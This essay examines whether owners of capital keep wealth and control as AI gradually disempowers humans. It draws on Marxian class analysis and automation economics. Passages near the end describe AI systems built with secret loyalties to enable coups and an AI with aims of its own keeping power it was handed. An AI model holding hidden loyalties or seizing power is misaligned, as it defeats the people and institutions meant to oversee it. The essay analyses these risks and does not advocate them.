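# Whether owners of capital are spared when humans lose control to AI

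## What owners of capital could keep or lose

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work and judgement. This would plainly threaten people who live on their wages, but its effect on capital owners, meaning people and institutions with legal title to productive assets or to shares in firms, is much less clear. A long tradition of class analysis holds that automation benefits whoever owns the machines, though Karl Marx, whose work underlies much of that tradition, held that owners are also constrained by competition. Some researchers on AI risk think owners could lose their influence along with everyone else.

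Owners of capital could keep their wealth but lose control over what they own. For example, a shareholder might own part of a firm in which AI systems choose the products, set the prices, pick the suppliers and decide how much profit to reinvest. Her shares gain value every year and the dividend rises, but she cannot change what the firm does. Her votes are too few to decide anything, and the directors approve whatever the systems propose because directors at rival firms do the same. If she sells in protest, the buyer will be in the same position.

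Both halves of her situation already exist, though mostly in different places. Shareholders commonly grow richer without having a say. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The public could buy only Class A stock, and all the Class A shares together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's own warning that buyers of this stock will generally not be able to change the result of a shareholder vote. People control Anthropic, however, so this example shows only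 the first half of her situation.

The other half, management by AI, is at an earlier stage. Delaware is considering a law that would let AI agents manage companies (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Skyfall AI, which sells AI management software, announced in November 2026 that it had bought three businesses and was running them autonomously on its own system. The company says a human owner still sets the direction.

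Whether the shareholder has won depends partly on what it means to be in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as being able to choose goals that are achievable but not inevitable, and then to achieve them reliably. So if the shareholder's only goal is to get richer, and she gets richer whatever she does, her success doesn't show that she is in control. Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level, so she may have complete control of her household budget but none over the firm that pays for it.

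### Four things that can come apart

Owners usually hold several things that people lump together as "owning" a firm. Four matter for this question: legal title, wealth share, control of the firm and collective control. An owner can lose any one of these and keep others.

Legal title is the claim to an asset that courts will enforce. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes newsletter software that gathers articles from the web, emails them to subscribers and collects the payments. If the record of who owns it disappeared, the software would keep publishing and collecting. An owner might even give up title on purpose. Fagan cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who asked why anyone would own an AI and pay taxes on it when they could program it to do their bidding, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. That person would have no title but would keep the benefits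 and much of the control. This is risky because Fagan would let new custodians claim ownerless systems under the property rule of first possession.

Wealth share is the fraction of all wealth or income that goes to a person or group, which is different from how much they have. Suppose a family owns a chain of bakeries outright and makes every decision itself, and its fortune doubles while the economy's total wealth grows tenfold. The family still owns and controls the bakeries and can buy more than before, but its wealth share has fallen to a fifth of what it was. The smaller share may not matter when the family buys bread or furniture, but it matters for anything the family has to bid for against richer rivals, such as land or political influence.

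Control of a firm is the power to decide in practice what the firm does with its assets. This power can depend very little on wealth, as the case of Anthropic's founders shows. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally. The seven co-founders own the company that holds this share. They also own about 240 million shares of ordinary stock each, according to Lichtenberg, who puts another holding of 846.8 million shares at about 5% of Anthropic. At that ratio, the founders' combined stake would be roughly a tenth. Each founder could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

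Arrangements of this sort have become common. Lichtenberg reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Shares in technology companies with two classes of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Shareholders can therefore do well out of a company they have no power to direct, though their lack of votes may not be the reason for the higher returns, since founders of the most sought-after companies are also the ones best placed to insist on such terms.

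Delegating decisions also falls short of losing control. Delegation here means handing decisions to an AI system while keeping the legal right to take them back. Owners already delegate to human managers because, as Fagan explains, managers with some discretion can respond to events their instructions don't cover. Once a machine can compute a decision, there is less reason to leave it to a manager, and Fagan thinks owners could eventually hand over even the big-picture monitoring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes temporary delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The hard cases lie in between, where an owner keeps the legal right to take decisions back but could not use it without ruinous losses.

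Collective control is the power of people together to change the direction of the economy or the state. It could outlast human control of firms. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a special corporate form for AI agents, the "A-corp", against the charge that it would speed up disempowerment. The paper concedes that AIs may come to control a large amount of the economy, but argues that humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Owners could also keep control of their firms while losing collective control of their industry. For example, every owner of a haulage firm might have complete control of that firm and prefer an industry that kept its human drivers, yet replace them because the other owners are doing so.

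In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for a related but more demanding condition, in which humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Rule by a single human dictator would not count, because a human would still be shaping events. So if a dozen owners ran the world through their AI systems, most people would have lost their share of collective control, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense. Much of the disagreement about owners is over whether those dozen could stay in control.

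### Losing influence and losing the means to live

The literature on gradual disempowerment distinguishes two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than before, but lose their influence. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs such as food and shelter. Bales's term "incapacitation" overlaps with absolute disempowerment but is broader, since it also includes losing the ability to form social connections and build a meaningful life.

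The shareholder in the opening case has suffered only a relative loss. How much that should trouble her depends on how secure her income is. She receives her dividend because a firm pays it, a bank credits it and a court would force them to do so if they refused. If she and people like her have no influence over any of these, she is relying on an arrangement she could not repair if it failed. Most people have always relied on banks and courts in this way, but the people who ran those institutions have needed other people's work, taxes and cooperation, and AI might remove that need.

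### Who is involved, and what Marx meant by a class

Workers live by selling their ability to work. Owners live at least partly on income from their assets. Managers run firms for the owners, with whatever power the owners, the law and the firm's complexity leave them. Officials make and enforce the rules that property rights depend on. AI systems may do the work of any of these people, and whether they will also come to hold property is an open question. Within a supervised trial scheme, the Delaware plan would give an AI agent its own legal entity that could sign contracts, own property and be sued (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The plan would still require one human (Cawley, 2026, *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*). It has met resistance in Congress, where the chairman of the House Oversight Committee wrote to Delaware's governor in October 2026 to request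 documents (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*).

A class, in Marx's sense, is a group of people who have the same relation to the things that production requires, such as land, factories and machines. Capitalists own these things and employ others to work with them. Workers own too little of them to live on, so they must sell their ability to work to capitalists. Income is a poor guide to class. A highly paid surgeon on a hospital's payroll is a worker by this test, and the owner of a struggling workshop with three employees is a capitalist. This is the usual reading of Marx, who never finished a formal definition. His chapter on classes, at the end of the third volume of *Capital*, breaks off after little more than a page.

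Marx also uses "capital" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. He means money or assets that someone uses to make more money by employing wage labour, so capital is a relation between people as well as a stock of equipment. A firm with no employees is therefore an awkward case for his theory, though it fits the everyday meaning.

### Three views of what happens to owners

In a class analysis, owners of capital gain as machines take over the work. They keep the money they used to pay in wages, and workers lose the bargaining power they had from being able to withhold their labour.

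Marx's own account offers owners less reassurance, because he thought a capitalist who fails to cut costs and reinvest will lose out to one who does. In his view, capitalists have power over their workers, but market competition determines much of how they use it.

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit et al.) argues that humans could lose influence even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system sets out to seize power. Machines would become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making, so owners, managers and officials who insisted on deciding for themselves would fall behind those who let AI decide.

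The Marxian and AI arguments look very similar here. Both depend on domination by competition, the pressure that the market puts on every firm and worker, owners included. This differs from class domination, the power of owners over people who must work for them to live. The AI argument may describe a new kind of loss or the same domination by competition carried further. If it is the same domination, Marxists have been studying the problem for a century and a half, and their remedies and failures are both relevant. If AI adds something new, such as a decision-maker that can replace the capitalist as well as the worker, changing who owns the firms might not solve the problem.

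*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a real risk that states will stop looking after citizens whose work no longer has economic value, and that power will gather in a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. But it says the gradual disempowerment argument gives little reason to think that these people would lose power too, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers and users did not intend.

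### A founder, a pension saver and a state fund

The answer may differ among owners. People tend to picture a founder with a majority of the votes, who has the best chance of keeping control of a firm, but even that control has limits. Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder on most matters, but a separate trust elects the majority of the board. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote their special share, its votes follow the split among the public's Class A shares. The share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. The founders could leave their fortunes to their children, but their control depends on enough of the original seven staying in that company.

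Large shareholders can have much less say than founders. Strategic partners including Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N stock. Financially, each of these shares entitles them to as much as a Class A share does, but they can vote only on matters where the law gives them a say.

A pension saver is even further from any decision. The fund usually owns the shares, a professional manager casts the votes, and the saver has a claim to an income in old age. Most savers live on their wages until then, so by Marx's test they are workers who happen to own a little capital. Owners as a class could easily gain from automation while a saver who loses her salary at forty-five, with a small pension pot she can no longer add to, does not. AI may also move more owners away from decisions about their capital. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*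 (2025) raises the possibility that the surest way to get high returns will be to pool as much capital as possible and let a few human or AI agents decide what to do with it.

A state fund, such as Norway's oil fund, invests on behalf of a whole population. The government that owns it can also pass laws, which gives it a part in collective control that founders and savers don't have. The citizens' position is weaker than it looks, because they have no shares to sell and must rely on officials to spend the returns on them. Those officials also need the citizens' work and taxes for now, but they would need them much less if the state could live off its fund.

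## The case that the owners of the machines win

The class argument begins with people who have only their work to sell. A machine that does the same work lowers the wages they can get, and the machine's owner keeps the difference.

### Marx on machines and the unemployed

Marx thought that employers bought machines to raise their profits, whether or not the work became easier. In *Capital Volume One*, he divides the working day into the hours in which workers produce enough to cover their wages and the hours in which they produce surplus value, the value beyond their wages that is the source of profit. Suppose the day lasts ten hours and workers need five of them to cover their wages. If machines make food and clothing a fifth cheaper, the employer can pay a fifth less without making anyone poorer. Four hours now cover the wage, and the employer gets six hours of surplus instead of five.

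Machines also make particular workers redundant. Factories had already narrowed many people's skill to handling a single tool, so when a machine took over that tool, the worker became, in Marx's word, "unsaleable". People who lose their jobs compete for others. Marx calls them the industrial reserve army, because employers can call them up when business expands and dismiss them when it slows. They also weaken the bargaining position of workers who still have jobs. A weaver who asks for a rise knows that an unemployed person would do the work for less, and an employer facing a strike can threaten to buy more machines.

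Liu (2025), in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, applies this account to AI. Amazon, for example, has taken business from traditional shops and automated much of its own work, but it has also hired enough people to become the second-largest employer in the US. Its workers live with the threat that machines will take their jobs. Liu also follows Marx in expecting capital to become concentrated among fewer owners, because small producers who cannot compete go out of business and have to look for work. Owners as a class can therefore win even though many of them stop being owners.

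On Liu's reading, Marx did not expect machines to leave most people without work as long as capitalism lasted. Profit depends on the surplus value that workers produce, and a large reserve army of unemployed workers makes labour so cheap that many employers have little reason to buy an expensive robot. David Ricardo, the English economist whose work Marx built on and criticised, took permanent unemployment more seriously. He saw that machinery could raise profits and rents even if the country's total income, including wages, did not grow. Displaced workers would then depend on how the rich spent their money, and Ricardo thought they would be better off if the rich hired servants instead of buying fine furniture.

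Marx's mechanism depends on employers still wanting workers. If AI could do every job, the unemployed would put no pressure on the employed, because nobody would have a job to protect. Owners might gain more than ever, but only because they no longer needed workers, which is closer to Ricardo's worry than to Marx's theory.

### When machines can replace all workers

Economists who draw little on Marx have reached a similar conclusion. Richard Freeman of Harvard called a 2015 paper "Who Owns the Robots Rules the World". He proposes that everyone hold a substantial stake in the machines that will compete for their jobs, a remedy that American Compass' *Don't Rage Against the Machines, Own Them* quotes with approval.

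The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future.

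The difference depends on how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which capital per worker changes when wages change by 1% relative to the cost of capital. When wages rise relative to the cost of capital, the income of machine owners rises relative to that of workers only if the elasticity is above 1. For example, if relative wages rise by 10% and firms use 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5 and the owners' relative income falls by about 5%. If firms instead use 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2 and the owners' relative income rises by about 9%.

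Most evidence suggests that the economy has been below that line in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not highly substitutable for labour, at least in the US. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. So when the rich accumulated more capital, the return on each unit fell and wages rose, and capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between about 20% and 40%.

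Robots that can swing the hammers would remove this limit. Trammell and Patel use "full automation" to mean that machines are plentiful and can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, possibly for high wages. But the machines would stay useful as they multiplied, and the number of workers would not keep pace, so the share of income going to the machines' owners would approach 100%.

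At that point the distribution of income would follow the distribution of capital, which is much less equal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. For shares in public companies they estimate well over 0.9, because the richest 1% of households hold 54% of the shares that households own and the poorest half hold 1%. The highest income Gini coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

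Owning a home would not help much. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, and a cheap house is not used to make robots, data or energy. Land might become valuable, but a modest house comes with little of it. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Inequality could still level off, perhaps at a Gini coefficient of 0.95, if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks. Trammell and Patel doubt that saving rates and returns will be equal, and small differences would compound. Suppose two heirs have equal fortunes that earn 20% a year. One reinvests 90% of the income and the other reinvests half. After fifty years the first is about 33 times as rich as the second. Large investors can also buy into fast-growing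 private companies that most savers can't. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

The winners are therefore a narrower group than owners in general. They start out rich, save nearly everything, take large but well-judged risks and limit what their heirs can spend. A founder or a state fund that spends slowly could do this. Someone with a small pension pot would fall further behind every year, and anyone who spent an inheritance would have no wage to rebuild it.

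### What the economists dispute

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, but not that the share will reach 100%. It could reach 100% if people had no comparative advantage in anything, which would make their work worthless, or if capital grew without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if each new machine, however many already exist, earns more than its own loss of value plus the return savers demand for waiting. Fast progress raises this required return because hardware becomes obsolete sooner. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the required return is 33% a year.

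A robot that could build a copy of itself within a year would easily meet that condition, but it might stop meeting it once land or energy ran short. Capital would then stop growing relative to labour, and its share might settle at 70% or 80%. This is a serious objection to the claim that labour's share will vanish, but it does much less to reassure workers, since a 70% capital share would be far above the historical range that Trammell and Patel give.

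Other economists doubt that people will want machines to do everything. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and went back to hiring more baristas per store. Imas argues that as people get richer, they spend more on things whose value depends partly on the person who provides them, such as teaching, therapy and live performance. In one experiment, Imas and a colleague asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised a print's value by 44% if a human had made it, but by only 21% if AI had. Imas thinks labour's share of income may well shrink, though not to zero. Even if people still want work done by humans, class relations can stay as they are, because a tailor or a barista may still work for someone else's profit.

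Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, sets out a case in which this objection would succeed. Let K be the amount of goods that machines provide for each person and L the amount of human services, and let a person's satisfaction be

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, so the formula has no built-in bias towards people. But an extra unit of machine-made goods is worth 10e^(−K), which shrinks quickly as their quantity, K, grows. The quantity of human services, L, cannot grow because the number of people is fixed. If K and L are both 1, and prices follow the value of an extra unit, about 9% of spending goes to human services. If K increases tenfold, that share rises to about 99%.

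Trammell thinks the real world will probably turn out differently. Some things that capital provides, such as natural beaches, will stay scarce. Others, like weapons and legal services, keep their value because people want more of them than their rivals have. Human services also take time to enjoy, and spending an evening at a concert means giving up more when machines offer far better entertainment. The performing arts also start from a low base, since wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6% of US output. Neither side can measure what people will want in an economy that doesn't exist yet, so it is still unclear how large labour's share will eventually be.

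A falling labour share need not mean falling wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, study a competitive economy in which doubling both capital and labour doubles output. They prove that wages peak at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. If labour's share is above that level, more automation raises wages while reducing the share. Workers could then become richer while owners became richer much faster, so workers would lose influence only relative to owners. The employer in the ten-hour example similarly gained without making the workers poorer.

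The economists disagree about remedies as well. Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries because investors would otherwise move their robot factories to wherever taxes were lowest. Albrecht replies that even a coordinated tax would discourage saving, which would leave firms with fewer machines and the remaining workers with lower wages. This objection matters most during the transition, because in a fully automated economy there are hardly any wages to lose. The economist Tom Holden would tax consumption instead, because he thinks what people spend matters more than what they own. Such a tax could pay for a comfortable life for everyone, but Trammell and Patel answer that only redistributing capital would also spread power.

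### When the powerful no longer need people

Rich people have always found it easier to buy machines than talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and could afford to spend far more on it, yet SpaceX pulled well ahead. If an AI system were as good as the best engineer, anyone who could pay for the computers could run thousands of copies. The rich would no longer have to recruit talented people, and talented people without money would lose their main way to move up.

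Even governments without a state fund to live on could lose their reasons to look after people. Selfish rulers have had a motive to build schools and hospitals because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that ran on AI would get little in return for that spending. Some writers call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with the resource curse, in which governments that live on oil revenue neglect citizens whose taxes they don't need.

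In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) asks who will control the people who control AI. Throughout history, the rich have depended on other people's labour and skill, which helped sustain public education and democratic government. If AI and robots ended that dependence, elites would have an incentive to undo those reforms and no incentive to pay for a universal basic income. They might come to see the rest of the population as a waste of energy. Carvalho treats the worst outcomes as unlikely but severe enough to plan for.

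In Carvalho's scenario, many owners of capital lose too. Governments competing for an advantage in AI give the leading companies special legal treatment, and those companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. They become partners of the security services and can punish a firm by cutting off its access to AI. The owner of an ordinary factory would still be a capitalist but would depend entirely on a few suppliers. Carvalho also thinks total output could fall rather than boom, because people could stop learning difficult skills once AI outperformed them.

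Democracies already spend heavily on people who will never work again, which weakens the argument from incentives. Pensioners vote, and most workers expect to become pensioners. Trammell and Patel think redistribution could become easier if democracy survived, because governments would no longer have to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work. They also suggest that ordinary people could keep some power through their ability to do damage, for example with engineered viruses. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of the position paper on gradual disempowerment, objected that viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. If the threat did work, Kulveit added, it would give the state a reason to want fewer people around. Votes look like the better protection, but they protect people only while officials and soldiers remain willing to carry out the results.

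### Rule by a few through loyal AI

A small group that wanted to rule alone would need to replace soldiers and officials. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* observes that even a dictator depends on them today. They can refuse to cooperate. A general who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider whether they will obey, but might not have to if the troops were robots.

Forethought, a research organisation, identifies three ways in which advanced AI could make a coup easier. The leaders of an institution could openly make its AI workforce loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems used by the government or the army, which would appear to serve the state until they acted for somebody else. Or a few people could gain exclusive access to AI that was better than any human expert at strategy, cyberattacks or weapons design. None of these requires a mass movement,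 and Forethought thinks such coups could happen even in established democracies.

Forethought thinks the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects. It does not list shareholders. A chief executive who gives the AI its instructions has an opportunity that an investor with a much larger stake lacks. The political argument therefore implies that the people who command the machines will win, whether or not they own them.

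### Obedience and enforceable title

All these accounts assume that AI systems do what their owners or commanders want. Marx did not need to defend the same assumption about power looms, because a loom could not pursue aims of its own. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists similar assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave mostly unstated: people keep most of the capital, they can still make sensible decisions about it when machines think far better than they do, and everyone respects their property rights however much they own. Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows if all these assumptions hold, but he finds it very hard to believe that they all would. The technology analyst Ben Thompson also thinks it odd that AI could become so capable and still remain under human control and today's property laws.

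The economic accounts also depend on enforceable property rights. If a ruler commanded an army of obedient machines and no longer needed investors' money or cooperation, nothing would stop that ruler from confiscating their shares. Shareholders need AI that obeys its owners, but they also need no single person to command enough of it to ignore the courts.

The ruler would not be secure either. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust the AI to hand that power over, and could not easily use people to keep the AI in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would have put it in an excellent position to keep the power.

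## The case that capital already rules the capitalists

Power looms did what their owners set them to do, but Marx thought that someone who owned a hundred of them had little choice in how to run them, because competition made most of the alternatives unprofitable. In this account, which he developed alongside the one in which owners win, capitalists have power over their workers but do not control the process that gives them that power. If Marx was right, owners lacked an important kind of control long before AI, and machines that followed every order would not give it to them.

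### Money that has to grow

A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread is finished once she has the bread. Marx writes this exchange as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. A capitalist starts with money, spends it on materials, machines and people's ability to work, then sells the product for more than he spent. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the larger sum. In a draft included in *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, he calls capital "self-valorising value", meaning value that produces more value.

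A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread can have enough bread, but no sum of money is enough to complete the process for a capitalist who invests money to make more. If £100 becomes £110, the £110 can be invested again in the same way. What the firm makes matters only because somebody has to want to buy it. Marx writes that for capital, each branch of industry is only a place to invest money in order to make more. Someone may open a boot factory because she loves boots, but as a capitalist she has a reason to close it if making sausages would be more profitable.

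Capital cannot hire anyone or sign a contract, so a person has to do this for it. Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified", someone who carries out capital's functions with consciousness and will. The phrase describes the capitalist's role, whatever their personality. A judge who dislikes a law still has to apply it as long as she is a judge. Similarly, a kind capitalist and a cruel one both have to make their capital grow, although they may treat people differently.

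Competition keeps capitalists to their role, much as higher courts keep judges to theirs. In *Capital*, Marx says that the general laws of capitalist production reach individual owners as "coercive laws of competition", and that owners experience them as their own motives. An owner may sincerely believe that buying a new machine was her own idea, and in a sense it was, but if she hadn't thought of it, a rival's lower prices would soon have pushed her to buy one.

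### One workshop doubles its output

Marx shows how the pressure works with an example in old British money, in which a shilling is 12 pence. A worker makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each article uses up sixpence of materials and equipment, and the work adds another sixpence of value, so the article sells for a shilling. The owner spends 6 of the day's 12 shillings on materials and equipment and 5 on the wage. The remaining shilling is surplus value.

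One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day. The day's work still adds six shillings of value, but spread over twice as many articles, that is only threepence each. Based on the labour that goes into it, each of his articles is worth ninepence. Its market value is still a shilling because, in Marx's theory, value depends on the labour that producers need on average, and nearly all of them use the old method. The owner could therefore charge a shilling, but he has twice as many articles to sell, so he drops the price to tenpence to attract more buyers. His surplus rises from one shilling a day to three.

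Marx doesn't work out the accounts of a rival who keeps the old method, but they follow from his figures.

| | Articles a day | Price each | Takings | Materials and equipment | Wage | Left for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every owner, old method | 12 | 12 pence | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| First owner to switch | 24 | 10 pence | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| Rival who keeps the old method | 12 | 10 pence | 10s | 6s | 5s | loss of 1s |
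| Every owner, new method | 24 | 9 pence | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

At tenpence, the rival loses a shilling a day. She could stop the loss by cutting her worker's wage from 5 shillings to 4, or by lengthening the day to 15 hours for the same pay. Marx leaves such wage cuts out of his example, though he says they are important in practice. Neither measure would save her for long, because the price keeps falling as other workshops adopt the new method.

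Once everyone has adopted the method, each article takes less labour on average, and its price has fallen to ninepence. The first owner loses his extra surplus and is back to a surplus of a shilling a day, but he now has to spend 17 shillings to get it instead of 11. Keeping his method secret would have prevented this only if he could also have stopped anyone else from discovering it.

The argument holds without Marx's theory of value, which most economists today reject. A firm whose costs are above the market price loses money on any theory, and economists of most schools expect competition to wear away extra profits. It does require that rivals can copy the method and that buyers care mainly about price. An owner with a patent or a famous brand might keep the 3 shillings for years. A law that binds every firm in a trade can also relieve the pressure, as English limits on factory hours did.

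Owners as a group may still gain. If the goods that become cheaper are ones workers live on, such as shirts, wages can fall and every employer's surplus can rise, as in the example of the ten-hour day. The owner who made shirts cheaper need not have intended this and was probably thinking about his own sales. Marx's two accounts are therefore consistent, because the competition that leaves each owner with little choice also makes owners richer as a class.

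### The same yoke from a different angle

Marx went further in "Results of the Direct Production Process", a draft chapter he left out of the published *Capital*. He wrote that the capitalist appears "just as much under the yoke of the capital-relation" as the worker, though from a different angle. The capital-relation is the relation between capitalists and the workers they employ.

In this passage, Marx argues that capital rules the capitalist because the capitalist has only one real purpose, which is to make value grow. The capitalist's work may be varied, including organising production and supervising people, but all of it serves that purpose. Marx calls this aim miserable and abstract, and says the hoarder has the same aim but pursues it less rationally. The argument doesn't rely on competition, so it would apply even to a monopolist if she cared only about making her capital grow.

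This version of the claim is harder to test than the one about competition. When competition forces owners to do something, those who refuse go out of business, and observers can count the bankruptcies. A monopolist who spends her life getting richer might be serving capital or pleasing herself, and her accounts would look the same either way. She could also stop. Some monopolists have given away most of their fortunes, which suggests that capital has little control over owners who have no competitors.

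Marx adds that in one respect the worker "stands higher" than the capitalist, because workers experience the process as enslavement and rebel against it, while the capitalist finds complete satisfaction in it. He and Friedrich Engels had made a similar point about twenty years earlier in *The Holy Family* (1845), where they wrote that property owners and workers share "the same human self-estrangement". Estrangement, or alienation, means that people's own activity and its products confront them as a power they don't control. But the propertied class feels "at ease and strengthened" by it, because owners take that power to be their own, while workers feel crushed by it.

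On this view, an owner's contentment is no evidence that she is free. That may be true, but if happy and unhappy owners both confirm Marx and Engels's claim that capital rules them, nothing owners feel could count against it. It is easier to accept the political consequence, that people who feel at ease with an arrangement are unlikely to end it, even if they don't control it.

### How later writers developed the idea

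The Danish philosopher Mau (2021), in *'The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations'*, says that Marxists largely ignored this side of Marx for about a century after his death. They explained the survival of capitalism by violence, which works on people's bodies, or by ideology, which works on what they believe. Mau adds economic power, which works by changing the conditions in which people have to support themselves. The phrase "mute compulsion" comes from a passage in *Capital* about workers, whom employers rarely need to force because they have to sell their labour to somebody.

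An owner can feel a mute compulsion too. In the workshop example, the fall in price to tenpence presses the rival to give up the old method, though nobody threatens her or tries to persuade her.

Mau calls class domination vertical and domination by value and competition horizontal. He complains that few people have asked how the two are related, and the workshop example suggests part of an answer. When the rival cuts her worker's wage to survive, she turns the horizontal pressure on her into vertical pressure on him. He has nobody below him in the firm to pass it on to, but he may pass some of it on at home. Mau points out that people who cook and raise children without pay also depend on capital, through somebody else's wage.

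The historian Moishe Postone, who wrote *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), and the German political scientist Michael Heinrich put even more weight on the pressure that everyone shares. According to *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, a 2026 lecture by the political theorist Cordelli, both read Marx as a critic of exploitation by capitalists and also of an impersonal domination that "the value form" imposes on workers and capitalists alike. The value form is the way a market society counts work, which is only by the money the products sell for. An owner can therefore organise a hard day's production and discover at the market that it was worth very little.

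Postone described a treadmill in Marx's theory. In the workshop example, a 12-hour day adds six shillings of value before output doubles, and still adds six once everyone has caught up. Producers then have to work at the new pace, which no one chose, to earn what they earned before.

Heinrich and Mau stress that capitalists hold economic power only to the extent that they act as personifications of capital. *Impersonal Domination in Marx's Capital*, a paper on their readings, distinguishes the capitalist class's domination of workers from the market's domination of society as a whole. Workers are subject to both, but capitalists only to the market. The paper also discusses how responsible capitalists are for conduct that competition forces on them. Marx wrote in the preface to *Capital* that he was less inclined than anyone to hold individuals responsible for relations that had made them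 what they were.

That seems too generous to some owners. The first to switch was already making a surplus and could have kept his old methods, at least until somebody else had the idea. The rival who followed him was losing a shilling a day, so although both acted under competition, she had much less choice.

### Can a market dominate anyone?

A market may force people to act without dominating them, just as a steep hill can force a cyclist to slow down without dominating her. Republican philosophers, who think a free person is one without a master, define domination as subjection to somebody's arbitrary or unchecked power. Marx took up their ideas, and *Marx’s Republican Communism*, Spectre's review of a book by Bruno Leipold, presents him as extending them beyond the power of a single individual. Philosophers disagree about whether they also apply to markets. Analytical Marxists, who restate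 Marx's claims using the methods of modern philosophy and economics, have always distrusted the value-form reading.

Cordelli thinks impersonal domination is incoherent. Domination requires being subject to a will, and a market has no will. Domination also usually involves treating someone as an inferior, but if everyone is equally subject to the market, no one is ranked below anyone else. Yet Cordelli agrees with Postone and Heinrich that owners are not in charge. Under what Cordelli calls the rule of none, investment determines which industries grow or shrink and which inventions get built, but no one decides what the overall result should be.

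Cordelli writes, "The mode of investment rules, not the investors." She argues that investors have no procedure for making decisions together, and that copying one another doesn't amount to one. They compete, and a pension saver and the company that manages her savings can want different things. Workers with savings are investors too, so it is hard to say where the class of investors stops. And if investors must cut labour costs to survive, the workers who lose out are not really subject to the investors' whims.

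Even an owner's power over workers depends on this process. Cordelli points to the American rust belt in the 1980s, where factories could still produce but investors no longer expected enough profit from them. The owners had legal title to the machines but soon had no workers to direct. This shows that ownership is a less secure source of power than it looks, but not that owners have no power while the business lasts. A landlord doesn't control house prices either, but still has power over a tenant who is behind with the rent.

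Jaarte looks for a position in between, in which no single agent dominates but a collective of people does. Investors could be such a collective if they reliably reacted the same way, for example by withdrawing their money when a government proposed a strict climate policy. Cordelli objects that they don't all react the same way. An investor who owns wind farms would gain from that policy. The objection is good for climate policy, where investors are on both sides, but less convincing for a policy such as a tax on all capital.

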